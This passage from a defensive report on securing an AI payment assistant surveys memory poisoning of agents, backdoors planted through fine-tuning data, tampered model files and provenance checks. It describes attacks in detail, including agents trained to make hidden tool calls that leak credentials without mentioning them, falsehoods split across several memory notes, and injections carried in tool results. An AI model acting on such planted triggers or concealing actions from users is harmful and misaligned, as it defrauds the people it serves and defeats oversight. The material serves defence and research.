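Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection rate for plausible attacks to 46.66 per cent, but also raised its false alarm rate to 5.33 per cent. Adapting PromptArmor did not improve it. Even the best detector would therefore miss more than half of plausible notes, such as the one giving Northgate's new telephone number.

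### Using a model to score notes

When fixed rules can't determine whether a note is safe to store, a gateway can send it to a second model for review. In published tests, the results have depended heavily on which model reviewed the notes.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested a trust score in agents that answer clinicians' questions from health records. Hospital staff share the agent's memory, which exposes it to MINJA, an attack that uses only queries. In this study, the attacker's queries claimed that one patient's data had moved to another patient's number.

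Existing notes offered some protection. The attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time on GPT-4o-mini when the memory was empty, but only 6.67 per cent of the time when it already held six genuine notes, two of them about the targeted patient. When the software retrieved ten notes instead of three, the rate rose to 38 per cent.

The defence used a guard model to score each proposed note from 0 to 1, based on whether the agent's code was safe and fitted the question, and whether the answer was correct. Further checks adjusted the score. The software stored only notes with high scores, lowered the scores as the notes aged, and ignored notes whose scores fell below a threshold.

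With GPT-4o-mini as agent and guard, the software rejected all 23 proposed notes, which kept out any poisoned ones but left memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151, all with a perfect score of 1.0, and 54 of those were poisoned. Filtering at retrieval could not help, since the poisoned notes had the same score as the genuine ones. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the defence filtered for the model's confidence rather than for safety. They do not report how accurately the defended agents answered ordinary questions. Part of the score also came from comparing answers with the correct ones in the dataset, which a working hospital would not have.

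Trusting memory entries less as they age could even favour the fraudster. Northgate's genuine number dates from January and the fraudster's is from March, so the genuine one would lose trust first.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) studied a threat closer to the one the payment assistant faces. The attacker sends emails and calendar invitations to an office assistant and has no access to the agent or its memory. The study tested 16 scenarios on five memory systems and four models. The agents saved the hostile content about 98 per cent of the time and acted on it about 60 per cent of the time.

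Their defence, AM-Sentry, has three levels of strictness for saving notes and an optional screen for retrieving them. At the middle level, a model scores each note from 0 to 1 for its origin (o), reliability (r), type (t) and future usefulness (u). The software then calculates:

usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t × (1 − o)

The software saves the note if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1.0, contact information 0.1 and a fact 0. An untrusted email has an origin score of 0.2. The fraudster's telephone number gets a vulnerability of 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.08. If the model rates the number as essential but unreliable, its usefulness is 0.6 and the software saves it. An instruction in the same email would have a vulnerability of 0.8, so the software would refuse it. This level therefore stops strangers' instructions but does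 little to stop false facts, although Torres and colleagues illustrate their attack with a false claim that a colleague's email address has changed.

At the strictest level, one model scores each note on a seven-point checklist, which includes whether the note could redirect messages, where it came from and whether it contradicts other notes. A second model then reviews the scores and source details for signs that the email has manipulated the first model. This level let through an average of 15 per cent of hostile notes with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 77 per cent with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the retrieval screen cut successful attacks to below 12 per cent on average for the first three models and 20 per cent for Llama.

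In Torres and colleagues' own test, a simulated working week that included genuine changes such as extended deadlines, the defence made the agent's answers only slightly less accurate. For one memory system that they report in detail, a score comparing the agent's answers with the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence, and the researchers chose the weights in the formulas by intuition.

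### Harm that appears only in combination

All of these checks judge a note when the agent proposes it. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a note is harmless at that point. The benchmark ran 1,227 cases on ten models. In the simplest cases, one note contains the whole falsehood. In others, the attacker spreads it over several notes, such as one saying that Northgate has two accounts offices, another that the second office handles bank queries, and a third giving that office's number. The remaining cases use a note that matters only in a particular situation, such as when the agent prepares a month-end report.

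The table shows how often the agent behaved as the attacker intended, and how often it answered correctly when no hostile note was present.

| Defence | One note | Several notes | Triggered note | All attacks | Correct without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% | 62.55% | 94.40% |
| Lower weight for unreliable sources at retrieval | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% | 52.42% | 93.98% |
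| Trust score of Sunil and colleagues | 8.36% | 29.80% | 36.99% | 27.27% | 92.98% |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% | 20.09% | 93.71% |
| Model as judge before saving | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% | 17.84% | 93.81% |
| Combined defence | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% | 10.70% | 93.77% |

The consistency check stops most single false notes, but more than a fifth of the other attacks still succeed. Lowering the weight of unreliable sources works mainly against falsehoods spread over several notes, perhaps because the attack fails if the search misses one of them. The combined defence uses checks before saving and at retrieval, and works best against every kind of attack.

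Ordinary accuracy barely changed, but that figure doesn't show how many genuine updates each defence rejected. A check that rejects contradictions would also reject the real Northgate's new telephone number, so the payment company's gateway quarantines a conflicting note instead of rejecting it.

Another 2026 paper titled *MemPoison*, subtitled *Bypassing Selective Memory Mechanisms to Plant Backdoors in LLM Agents*, presents an attack rather than a benchmark. It targets memory systems in which a model extracts and rewrites notes before saving them. This rewriting can accidentally remove an attacker's trigger. *MEMSAD* (2026) found that one such system, Mem0, completely broke the retrieval triggers of an older attack, AgentPoison. The MemPoison attack disguises its trigger as a name because models tend to copy names unchanged.

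*MEMSAD* also tested GPT-4o-mini as a judge of proposed notes. It caught every poisoned note, but those notes contained obvious phrases like "override all safety checks". Each check took about 1.2 seconds, which is tolerable because each note is checked only once.

Other defences compare an agent's stored notes with one another. A-MemGuard (2025) looks for retrieved notes that disagree with the consensus. Torres and colleagues argue that this suits agents that remember how they solved tasks, but not factual memory, which has no lines of reasoning to compare. For example, a telephone number does not lead to a conclusion that other notes could share or contradict.

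*MemShield* flags groups of retrieved notes that share a writer or context or were written in a short burst, without judging their content. It caught at least 93 per cent of coordinated attacks, while a model that judged the notes one by one caught 31 per cent with Llama 3.1 70B and none with a smaller model. The method needs the gateway to have recorded who wrote each note and when, and it would find no burst in a single email with a single telephone number.

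### Discovering the note weeks later

Suppose the clerk approves the number ending in 7781 without ringing the old one. Two weeks later, the fraudster writes again to ask for payment to a new account. The clerk rings 7781, and he confirms the change. She updates the supplier register, and the company pays on 24 March. On 31 March, when the false note is four weeks old, the real Northgate asks where its money is.

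A security test on 3 March would have found nothing wrong. A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied this kind of delay in 2,614 simulated attacks, each with several steps. In an article carried by the South African site Stuff, the Regina researcher explains that some attacks looked like normal behaviour for much of an interaction. Notes with a trigger and slow changes to memory could escape tests that examined each step separately. In some attacks, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less so at the next. The article gives no detection rates, but it supports testing an agent over a series of sessions. A test of the payment assistant would plant a false number, let several ordinary tasks pass and then ask for a change of bank details.

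Delay also gives a false note time to spread. In *MemoryDojo*'s (2026) formal model, each session reads the memory left by the previous one, and the software then updates that memory from what happened in the session. A session that loads a false note can therefore write new notes based on it.

After a wrong payment, an investigator needs to find the note that caused it. If the software logged the notes it loaded for each task, she can rerun the task with one note missing and see whether the result changes. *DriftGuard* (2026) points out that this takes one rerun for every note retrieved. The method can also fail if the same number appears in two notes, because removing either one leaves the other in place. *MemAudit* (2026) combines this kind of causal test with a search for notes that look out of place.

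Some errors are easier to find with an ordinary program. Each night, the company could run one that compares every supplier's telephone number in memory with an independently checked list and reports any differences. This check would have found 7781 on the first night.

### Rollback with an append-only log

An append-only log records every change to memory as a new entry and never overwrites an old one. If one note replaces another, the log keeps both and records the replacement. Applying all the entries in order produces live memory, the notes that the agent can currently search.

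By 31 March the payment assistant's log has ten entries.

| Entry | Date | Source | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 January | Clerk | Northgate's number ends in 2260 |
| 2 | 15 January | Clerk | Northgate invoices monthly |
| 3 | 2 February | Harlow Print, email | Harlow's contact is Dana Reed |
| 4 | 9 February | Clerk | Harlow's office closes on Fridays |
| 5 | 3 March | Fraudster, email | Northgate's number ends in 7781 (false) |
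| 6 | 5 March | Clerk | Northgate uses six-digit order numbers |
| 7 | 10 March | Harlow Print, email | Harlow has a new postal address |
| 8 | 12 March | Assistant, from entries 2, 5 and 6 | Summary: Northgate invoices monthly, uses six-digit order numbers, number ends in 7781 |
| 9 | 17 March | Clerk | Harlow wants payment notices by email |
| 10 | 24 March | Assistant, from entry 8 | Task record: rang 7781 to confirm Northgate's new bank details |

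Entry 5 replaced entry 1, and the summary in entry 8 replaced entries 2, 5 and 6, so live memory consists of entries 3, 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Seven of the ten entries (1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 9) hold genuine facts. A good rollback should keep all seven and remove the false number.

An administrator who started by deleting every live note from the fraudster's address would find none, because his note was already merged into a summary whose author is the assistant. The number survives in entries 8 and 10.

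She could instead restore the snapshot from the evening of 2 March, before his email arrived. This removes the number, but also everything the company learned afterwards, including two facts about Harlow Print unrelated to the fraud. The later she discovers the false note, the more she loses. If the company keeps snapshots for only two weeks, she has no clean one to restore.

A more selective method is to delete entry 5 and everything derived from it, which she can find by following the "derived from" fields to entries 8 and 10. If she stops there, the company loses all its genuine notes about Northgate, because the false note had replaced one and the summary had replaced the other two. She also has to restore those notes, entries 1, 2 and 6, which are still in the log. The assistant can then write a new summary from them.

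| Method | Genuine facts left in memory | Facts lost | False number removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete live notes from the fraudster's address | 6 of 7 | 1 | No |
| Restore the snapshot of 2 March | 4 of 7 | 6, 7 and 9 | Yes |
| Delete entry 5 and everything derived from it | 4 of 7 | 1, 2 and 6 | Yes |
| Do the same and restore what those entries replaced | 7 of 7 | None | Yes |

The best result depends on complete records. *MemTX* (2026) describes a system that works much like the last method. It revokes false statements and quarantines summaries until the software can rebuild them from sound sources. But it can't repair a derivation that nobody recorded. If the software had stored entry 8 without listing entry 5 among its sources, the rollback would have left the summary in place.

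Recording too many dependencies can instead make a rollback delete legitimate notes. Software can log every note that was in the context when the model wrote a new one, but the model may have used only some of them. *MemShift* (2026) found that such a list only approximates what a note depends on. If the Northgate summary happened to be in the context when the assistant saved entry 9, a rollback based on that list would also delete Harlow's preference for payment notices. The administrator can quarantine such borderline notes and have a clerk review them.

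The number may also remain outside live memory. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists retrieval indexes, caches, workflow rules, skills and external systems among the places where a deleted note's influence can persist. An agent like HERMES, which copies its memory at the start of a session, needs a restart before the rollback takes effect. The assistant could also reread the fraudster's email, which is still in the mailbox, and propose the same note again, so the company should block the message and its sender.

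*MemTX* reverses actions that a tool can undo and records the rest as irreversible. Rollback doesn't recover the money in this case, so a person would have to call the bank.

### Tests of recovery

Researchers have begun to test whether poisoned memory can be repaired, mostly on small or artificial stores. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test with 30 hostile notes. It scores a recovery method by the share of hostile notes removed (E), the share of useful ones kept (U) and how well it prevents the hostile ones from coming back (R):

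score = 2EU / (E + U) × R

Doing nothing gives E = 0 and wiping the memory gives U = 0, so both score zero. Restoring the payment assistant's snapshot removes every false note (E = 1) but keeps four of the seven genuine ones (U ≈ 0.57). With R at its maximum of 1, the score is 0.73.

The best of the seven methods in the *memorywire* test deleted everything from untrusted sources and scored 0.64. It handled most types of hostile note, including some whose origin the attacker had disguised. If a note from a trusted source was genuine except for a hostile instruction, no automatic method that spared the rest of memory could remove the instruction without also deleting the genuine fact. The system sends such notes to a person. The payment company would have to do the same with a summary like entry 8 if it had no log.

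*MemSecBench* tested whether agents could repair their own poisoned memory, using 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent, model and memory system. Each agent received the same neutral request to clean up. A repair counted only if a check of the stored notes, regardless of what the agent claimed, found that the hostile content was gone and all the required genuine notes were still there. Agents succeeded in 56.1 per cent of the cases in which the poisoning had worked. Changing only the memory system shifted this rate by as much as 41.3 percentage points. A company that asks its assistant to forget something should therefore check the stored notes afterwards.

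A gentler approach is to weaken suspect notes instead of deleting them, then strengthen those that prove harmless. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) tested this on two agents. On a health-record agent, accuracy was 85.03 per cent with the best restoration setting and 67.38 per cent without restoration. On the other agent, accuracy was 61.20 per cent with restoration and 38.00 per cent without it, and one measure of attack success also returned to 100 per cent without restoration. Flagging too many notes as suspect can therefore do serious damage unless the mistakes are reversed.

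Repair works well when the investigator knows which notes are false. Gao and colleagues knew because they had planted the notes themselves. In cases where the agent had given the attacker's answer, they removed the planted notes from the search results. The agent then answered correctly in 95.7 per cent of cases with a single false note, 88.9 per cent with several and 92.2 per cent with a triggered one.

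Confirming that no poisoned memory remains is harder. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a failed search doesn't prove that the agent has forgotten something, because a related note may still reveal it when the model reads that note directly. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found no long-term case study of memory rollback in a working business and no agreed targets for how quickly a system should recover or how much recent memory it may lose. The payment company would have to set those targets itself, by planting a harmless false note in a copy of the agent's memory and timing how long its staff take to remove every trace.

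## How can a fine-tuned model be compromised, and what does dataset provenance show?

The payment company can read every line of the assistant's prompt template, policy documents and memory notes, but no single number in the model's weights corresponds to a rule about bank details. If someone has trained the model to behave harmfully, an administrator has no entry to delete. She can still find out where the model file came from, which examples the company trained it on and who handled those examples.

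### Fine-tuning and adapters

Developers pretrain a language model on a large body of text, much of it from the web, and then train it to act as an assistant. A customer who fine-tunes the model trains it further on its own examples, each of which pairs a context with the response the model should give. The training software runs the model on the context, compares the output with that response and adjusts the weights slightly to make the response more likely. In the payment company's examples, the context is a past request with its invoice, and the response is the payment draft that a clerk approved. The software does not check whether a draft is legitimate, so a fraudulent one trains the model as effectively as a genuine one.

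Full fine-tuning adjusts all the model's weights. A method called LoRA needs less computing power because it leaves those weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software combines with them. The company then has two files to protect, the model and the adapter, because a malicious adapter can change the behaviour of an uncompromised model.

An attacker can plant a backdoor through the training examples, replace or alter the model file, or publish a backdoored base model and wait for customers to fine-tune it.

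### Poisoned training examples

Suppose the company fine-tunes the model on past payment cases, and the contractor who prepares them adds forged ones in which the approved payment goes to whatever account number follows a particular phrase in the invoice. He can then get the model to approve a payment to his own account by emailing an invoice that contains the phrase followed by his account number.

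The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs depends surprisingly little on the size of the dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, each containing ordinary text, a trigger and gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not enough. The attack worked about as well on the largest models as on the smallest, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of their training tokens.

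The figure of 250 therefore comes from pretraining experiments with an attack that only disrupts the output. In separate fine-tuning experiments, Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference, and they got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. Adding genuine cases is therefore unlikely to protect the payment company's model from forged ones.

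*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tests whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues did not test. It also covers agents, which they left to future work. It assumes an attacker who can add only a small amount of text to the pretraining data and doesn't know how developers will train the model afterwards. Backdoors survived harmless later training, and they worked more often in larger models in every configuration. In most configurations, ordinary prose describing the behaviour was more effective than sample conversations demonstrating it. A filter that searches the training text for suspicious conversations would miss such prose.

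Companies often fine-tune agents on traces, which are records of everything an agent observed and did during a task. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) poisoned such traces to make agents send users' private data to an outside server. They tested the attack on two standard sets of tasks, one in a simulated online shop and the other on websites. In the shop, with 4,000 clean traces, 40 poisoned ones had no effect and 80 produced the attacker's action in only 1 per cent of tasks, but 100 produced it in 97 per cent. On the web tasks, with 45,000 clean traces, the attack first had some success at 225 poisoned traces and reached 99 per cent at 454. The number needed varies with the task, and the effect sets in abruptly. In the shop, removing half the poisoned traces might disable the backdoor completely if there were 100, but probably not if there were 400.

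The poisoned agents completed ordinary tasks as well as clean ones, so an accuracy test would not have exposed them. Boisvert and colleagues also tried screening the data with four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag harmful content, but none caught more than 8 per cent of the poisoned traces. The one that caught the most also flagged 52 per cent of the clean shop traces because they contained addresses and card numbers, as payment cases do.

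### Triggers and hidden actions

A trigger can be as ordinary as a date. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent fine-tuned on pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair were identical, except that one gave a date in 2026 and included an extra tool call that sent login credentials to the attacker. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), the agent made the hidden call on at least 99.6 per cent of triggered requests and never mentioned it in its visible replies. A customer who tested this agent in December 2025 would have found nothing wrong, but it would have begun leaking credentials in January 2026.

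*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by a topic of conversation. When that topic comes up, the agent reads its stored data about the user and sends it out in tool calls that resemble ordinary searches. *Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026) describes an attack that runs over several sessions. The agent saves its progress to memory, so after a single trigger it can wait for further conditions before acting. Rolling back the memory would interrupt this attack, but the backdoor would remain in the model's weights.

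### A base model with a backdoor

The payment company's own fine-tuning may not overwrite a backdoor in the model it bought. When Boisvert and colleagues trained poisoned agents further on thousands of clean examples, the backdoor still worked in over 90 per cent of tasks for a simulated airline and in all the web tasks. Hostile examples had made up a quarter or half of these agents' earlier training data, so a weaker backdoor might fade sooner. In one of Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, clean training slowly weakened a backdoor.

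Boisvert and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for completing tasks, on an agent trained on data that was only 5 per cent poisoned. The agent's success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35 to 45 per cent, but the attack's success rate stayed above 99 per cent. An agent can leak a customer's data and still complete the customer's order, so the reward did not penalise the leak.

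A more deliberate method is to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train it away in the hope of removing the unknown one too. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, using backdoors that triggered actions such as transferring money. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the original about 56 per cent of the time. In 35 of 40 runs, training the second backdoor away left the original working in less than 5 per cent of triggered tasks. Backdoors were harder to remove when a model had several, and planting a new one erased only about 36 per cent of them.

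The planting step can also make the original trigger set off the defender's planted action, so that action should be harmless. The larger difficulty for the payment company is that it couldn't tell whether the method had worked, because it wouldn't know the original trigger. Huang and colleagues could test the trigger because they had chosen it.

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning a model triggered its backdoor. A check of the downloaded file could miss such a backdoor, so the company should repeat its checks after fine-tuning the model.

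### Tampered and substituted files

Loading a model file can compromise a computer before anyone has asked the model a question. Some formats used with PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, can contain code that runs while the file loads, so an attacker can take control of the machine without needing a trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) classes this as conventional malware and recommends malware scanners as a first defence.

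A company can also download a different model from the one it intended, even when it uses the correct name. Hugging Face identifies a model by its publisher's name and the model's name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the abandoned name and upload a different model at the old address. Software that fetches the model by name then downloads the replacement.

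The danger is greatest after a transfer. If one organisation takes over another's models, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so customers' software keeps working and they have no reason to update the address. If the old organisation then closes its account and an attacker registers its name, a model the attacker uploads to the old address takes precedence over the redirect, and customers' software would load it without any noticeable interruption.

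Saraf and Balassiano, of Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, carried out this attack through the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They registered abandoned names that the catalogues still listed, uploaded models containing code that connected back to their own server, and gained access to the machines where the services ran the models. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose publishers have disappeared. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim.

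### Pinned revisions, safe formats and signatures

Saraf and Balassiano recommend that developers pin a model to a specific revision, identified by a hash, instead of fetching whatever is currently at the address. An attacker who recreated the account could not supply different files under the same hash, so the download would fail. For important systems, they advise scanning and checking the model, then copying it to storage the company controls. The payment company should do the same with any adapter.

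The security blog Hive Security recommends safetensors, a file format that by design cannot execute code when a model is loaded. If a model is available only as a PyTorch file, a restricted loading option reduces the risk. Neither measure protects against a backdoor in the weights, and using a safe weight format does not check a chat template supplied with the weights.

The company still needs a trustworthy source for the hash. If it copies the hash from the same page as the model, an attacker who controls the page can replace both. A digital signature solves this by tying the hash to a key that only the publisher holds. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for signing models of any format and size, developed under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF).

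Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains the first step. The publisher's software hashes every file in the model's folder and lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, which the publisher signs. Before loading the model, the customer's software checks the signature, recomputes the hashes and refuses the model if any file differs. It must also check who signed the manifest, because an attacker can validly sign his own model with his own key. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

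OpenSSF considers signing particularly important because the team that trains a model is usually not the team that deploys it. But a signature proves only who signed the files and that nobody has changed them since. If the training data contained forged payment cases, an honest developer would unknowingly sign the backdoored model. *Agents of Chaos* likewise notes that hashes, model documentation and records of origin improve transparency but do not by themselves establish that a model behaves safely.

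### A provenance record

A provenance record lets the company check the training examples as well as the finished model file. The record for the payment assistant's training data might look like this.

| Field | Entry | What it helps the company do |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 3,700 cases from the accounts archive, 300 from a contractor, each case labelled | Find every example from one source |
| Collection date | Archive exported 12 January, contractor's cases received 19 January | Identify data collected during a break-in |
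| Hash on arrival | One for each file | Detect later changes |
| Transformations | Script removed clerks' names, then a second script merged the files, with script versions and hashes before and after each step | Locate the step at which a bad example entered |
| Approver | Head of accounts, 2 February, for the final hash | Confirm who accepted this exact version |
| Link to checkpoint | Signed statement from the training system | List the models trained on the data |

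A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. To make the signed link, the training system computes the dataset's hash immediately before training starts and the checkpoint's hash when training finishes. It then signs a statement containing both hashes, the base model's revision and the training code's version. The deployment software accepts only checkpoints with a valid statement whose dataset hash matches the one the head of accounts approved. If an employee swapped the dataset after her approval, the software would reject the resulting checkpoint.

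If the company later learns that the contractor took a bribe, an investigator can find his 300 cases and list the checkpoints trained on them. The investigator can then restore the last checkpoint from before the cases were used and have the model retrained without them.

The record doesn't show whether the cases were genuine. The contractor's forgeries would have a correct source, date and hash, and the head of accounts may have approved them after reading only a few. The company also can't easily prove that the training system's statement is true, because repeating a training run rarely produces exactly the same weights. Anyone who controls that system can sign a false statement, so few people should have access to it.

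The record also usually stops at the base model. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif points out that current model signing leaves out training-data provenance, and that common formats for listing a model's origins provide no cryptographic verification. He proposes an unbroken chain of signed statements from the training data to the model's output. The draft is one person's proposal, not an adopted standard.

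### Auditing a sample

Someone still has to look at the examples. If a dataset of N examples contains K poisoned ones and a reviewer reads n examples chosen at random, the probability that she sees at least one poisoned example is about

P = 1 − (1 − K/N)ⁿ

The term in brackets is the chance that a single example is clean, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all n are clean. If 250 examples in a set of 1,000,000 are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 1,000 has a probability of 1 − 0.99975¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 22 per cent, of finding at least one of them. If the same 250 are in a set of 100,000, the probability is 1 − 0.9975¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 92 per cent.

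| Examples in the set | Poisoned | Examples read | Chance of seeing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 12,000 | 95% |
| 100,000 | 250 | 1,000 | 92% |
| 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 92% |

The last row uses the numbers that were enough to backdoor Boisvert and colleagues' shop agent. A small company can therefore audit its own fine-tuning data with fairly little effort, but the developer of a large model is much less likely to find poisoned examples, because the number an attacker needs doesn't grow with the dataset.

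All these figures assume that the reviewer recognises every poisoned example she reads. If she recognises only one in ten, the 92 per cent for the set of 100,000 falls to 22 per cent, the same as if the set contained 25 poisoned examples instead of 250. A forged payment case may look exactly like a genuine one unless she compares the account number with the supplier register. The payment company should have a program make that comparison for every case and have the reviewer check what a program can't.

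Provenance can make poisoned examples easier to find if it points to a suspicious source. Suppose all 250 poisoned examples in the set of 1,000,000 came from one contributor who supplied 5,000. A reviewer who read 60 of that contributor's examples at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one poisoned example. But if the company has 200 contributors of that size and no reason to suspect any of them, reading 60 from each means reading 12,000 examples, as many as the random sample in the table. Once the reviewer finds one poisoned example, she can use the provenance record to identify its contributor and examine that person's other examples.

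### Scanning the finished model

In *The Trigger in the Haystack: Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), Microsoft researchers describe a scanner they developed to look for backdoors in the model itself. It relies on the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, and that backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well.

The scanner first prompts the model with only the markers that normally open a conversation, which can make the model reproduce fragments of its training data. It then extracts recurring strings from these fragments as possible triggers and tests how the model reacts to each one. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt. It also makes the output much less random, because the model switches to the attacker's chosen response. An approximate trigger often works too,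 so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact string.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The result on clean models is limited evidence that false positives are rare, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5 per cent of the time.

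Microsoft tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The scanner needs the model's weights, so a company can't scan a model that it uses only through a vendor's online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and it did less well on models that wrote insecure code in varying forms. The backdoor in the forged payment cases also produces a different output each time, because the account number comes from the invoice. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested their own backdoored model in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* and found only weak signs of the memorisation the scanner depends on.

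*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a LessWrong post, argues that nobody can find a good backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants. It reasons that models contain countless harmless habits of the same kind, such as switching to Spanish when a prompt begins with a request for it, and that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. Microsoft's results are evidence against the second reason, at least for the fairly simple backdoors it tested, but an attacker who knew about the scanner could try to reduce those traces.

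The payment company does know that a thief would want a payment to the wrong account, but working back from that action to the trigger is difficult. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this with triggers defined by meaning, such as a particular year. They succeeded on simple test models but failed in more realistic settings. Watching for the action is more practical. *Model-as-a-Trojan* reports that monitoring tool calls at runtime caught SilentCall's agent, although the agent's replies revealed nothing. For the payment assistant, ordinary software could stop any draft with an unapproved account, even if nobody discovered the trigger.

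### Comparing the new model with the old one

A reviewer can see which line a developer deleted from a prompt template. Fine-tuning may change billions of weights at once, and she can't learn anything from a list of the differences, so she has to compare how the model behaves before and after fine-tuning.

Before releasing a new checkpoint, the company can give it and the current model the same few hundred payment requests, with the tools replaced by harmless copies that only record calls. A program compares the recorded calls field by field and shows a reviewer every difference in the account, the amount or the tools used. Comparing only the models' replies could miss an attack like the one in SilentCall, where the agent hid an extra call from the user. The tests should also vary things that are normally constant, such as the date, the language and the supplier's country, since any of them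 could be a trigger. The comparison will still miss a backdoor if no test contains its trigger, such as a phrase in an invoice, or if both models inherited it from the same base model.

Researchers have tried to overcome this by comparing the models' internal activity. Boisvert and colleagues tested a method called Watch the Weights, which identifies the main directions in which fine-tuning changed a model and flags tasks that activate them unusually. It caught every attack but also flagged 97 per cent of the harmless airline tasks and all the harmless web tasks. They attributed these false alarms to differences between the agents' actual work and the examples used to define normal activity.

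Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models diverge on prompts close to the trigger. An auditor reads the prompts with the largest differences and looks for a common theme.

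They ranked 518 groups of prompts in this way and scored each ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top it placed the groups related to the backdoor. For a backdoor triggered by gushing enthusiasm for Harry Potter, the better of two scoring methods gave 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For one triggered by a fixed string, the score was 0.40, compared with 0.17. An adaptive attack that trained the backdoored model to resemble the public one failed to hide the difference without weakening the backdoor. But the test prompts included a few groups that the researchers had chosen to be close to the triggers. A company would depend on its own prompts being close enough. For the payment assistant, real invoices from many suppliers are probably the best choice.

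### Training on the agent's own logs

Fine-tuning the assistant on its own logs is risky because they contain text from every stranger who has emailed the accounts office. The logs look like ideal examples for the next round of fine-tuning because they are free and record everything the assistant read and did while completing thousands of payments.

Boisvert and colleagues tested how an attacker could exploit this without access to the dataset. They had one agent collect traces to train a second, and placed hostile instructions in the tool results or web pages that the first agent read. In the shop, the instructions came from a tool that posed as a compliance logger. When the first agent obeyed, its mistake became a training example for the second.

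After this training, the second agent obeyed the same instructions in 100 per cent of shop tasks, up from 17 per cent, and 92 per cent of web tasks, up from 41 per cent. The attacker still had to show the agent the instructions again, so the training mainly made an injection that had sometimes worked succeed almost always. The agent also performed better on ordinary tasks, which would encourage a company to release the new version.

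Filtering traces by success didn't prevent this. For the web tasks, one model inferred each trace's goal and another kept only the traces that convincingly achieved it, but poisoned traces passed both steps. The best guardrail model then caught 69 per cent of the poisoned web traces with no false alarms. More than 370 remained, well above the 225 at which the direct attack had begun to work. For the shop tasks, the best guardrail model caught only 21 per cent of the poisoned traces and flagged half the clean ones.

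The payment company can't exclude every session that contains outside text, because nearly all include a supplier's email. It can wait before using a session, perhaps for 60 days, so that a supplier that hasn't been paid has time to complain. A program can then drop any session with a tool call to an unapproved account or recipient, even if the payment was correct. The company should also drop sessions that loaded a memory note it later revoked.

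Limiting the number of examples from any one sender would also help. In the shop experiment, 40 directly poisoned traces had no effect, so a fraudster limited to five examples per sender would have needed to pose as many different suppliers. The exact threshold for payment cases is unknown, and the limit works only if the logs identify senders reliably. The company should use the clerk's final approved draft as the response in each example, with the account number taken from the supplier register, so that the model doesn't learn from a number the assistant copied out of an email.

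## Can an agent treat tool output as data and never as instructions?

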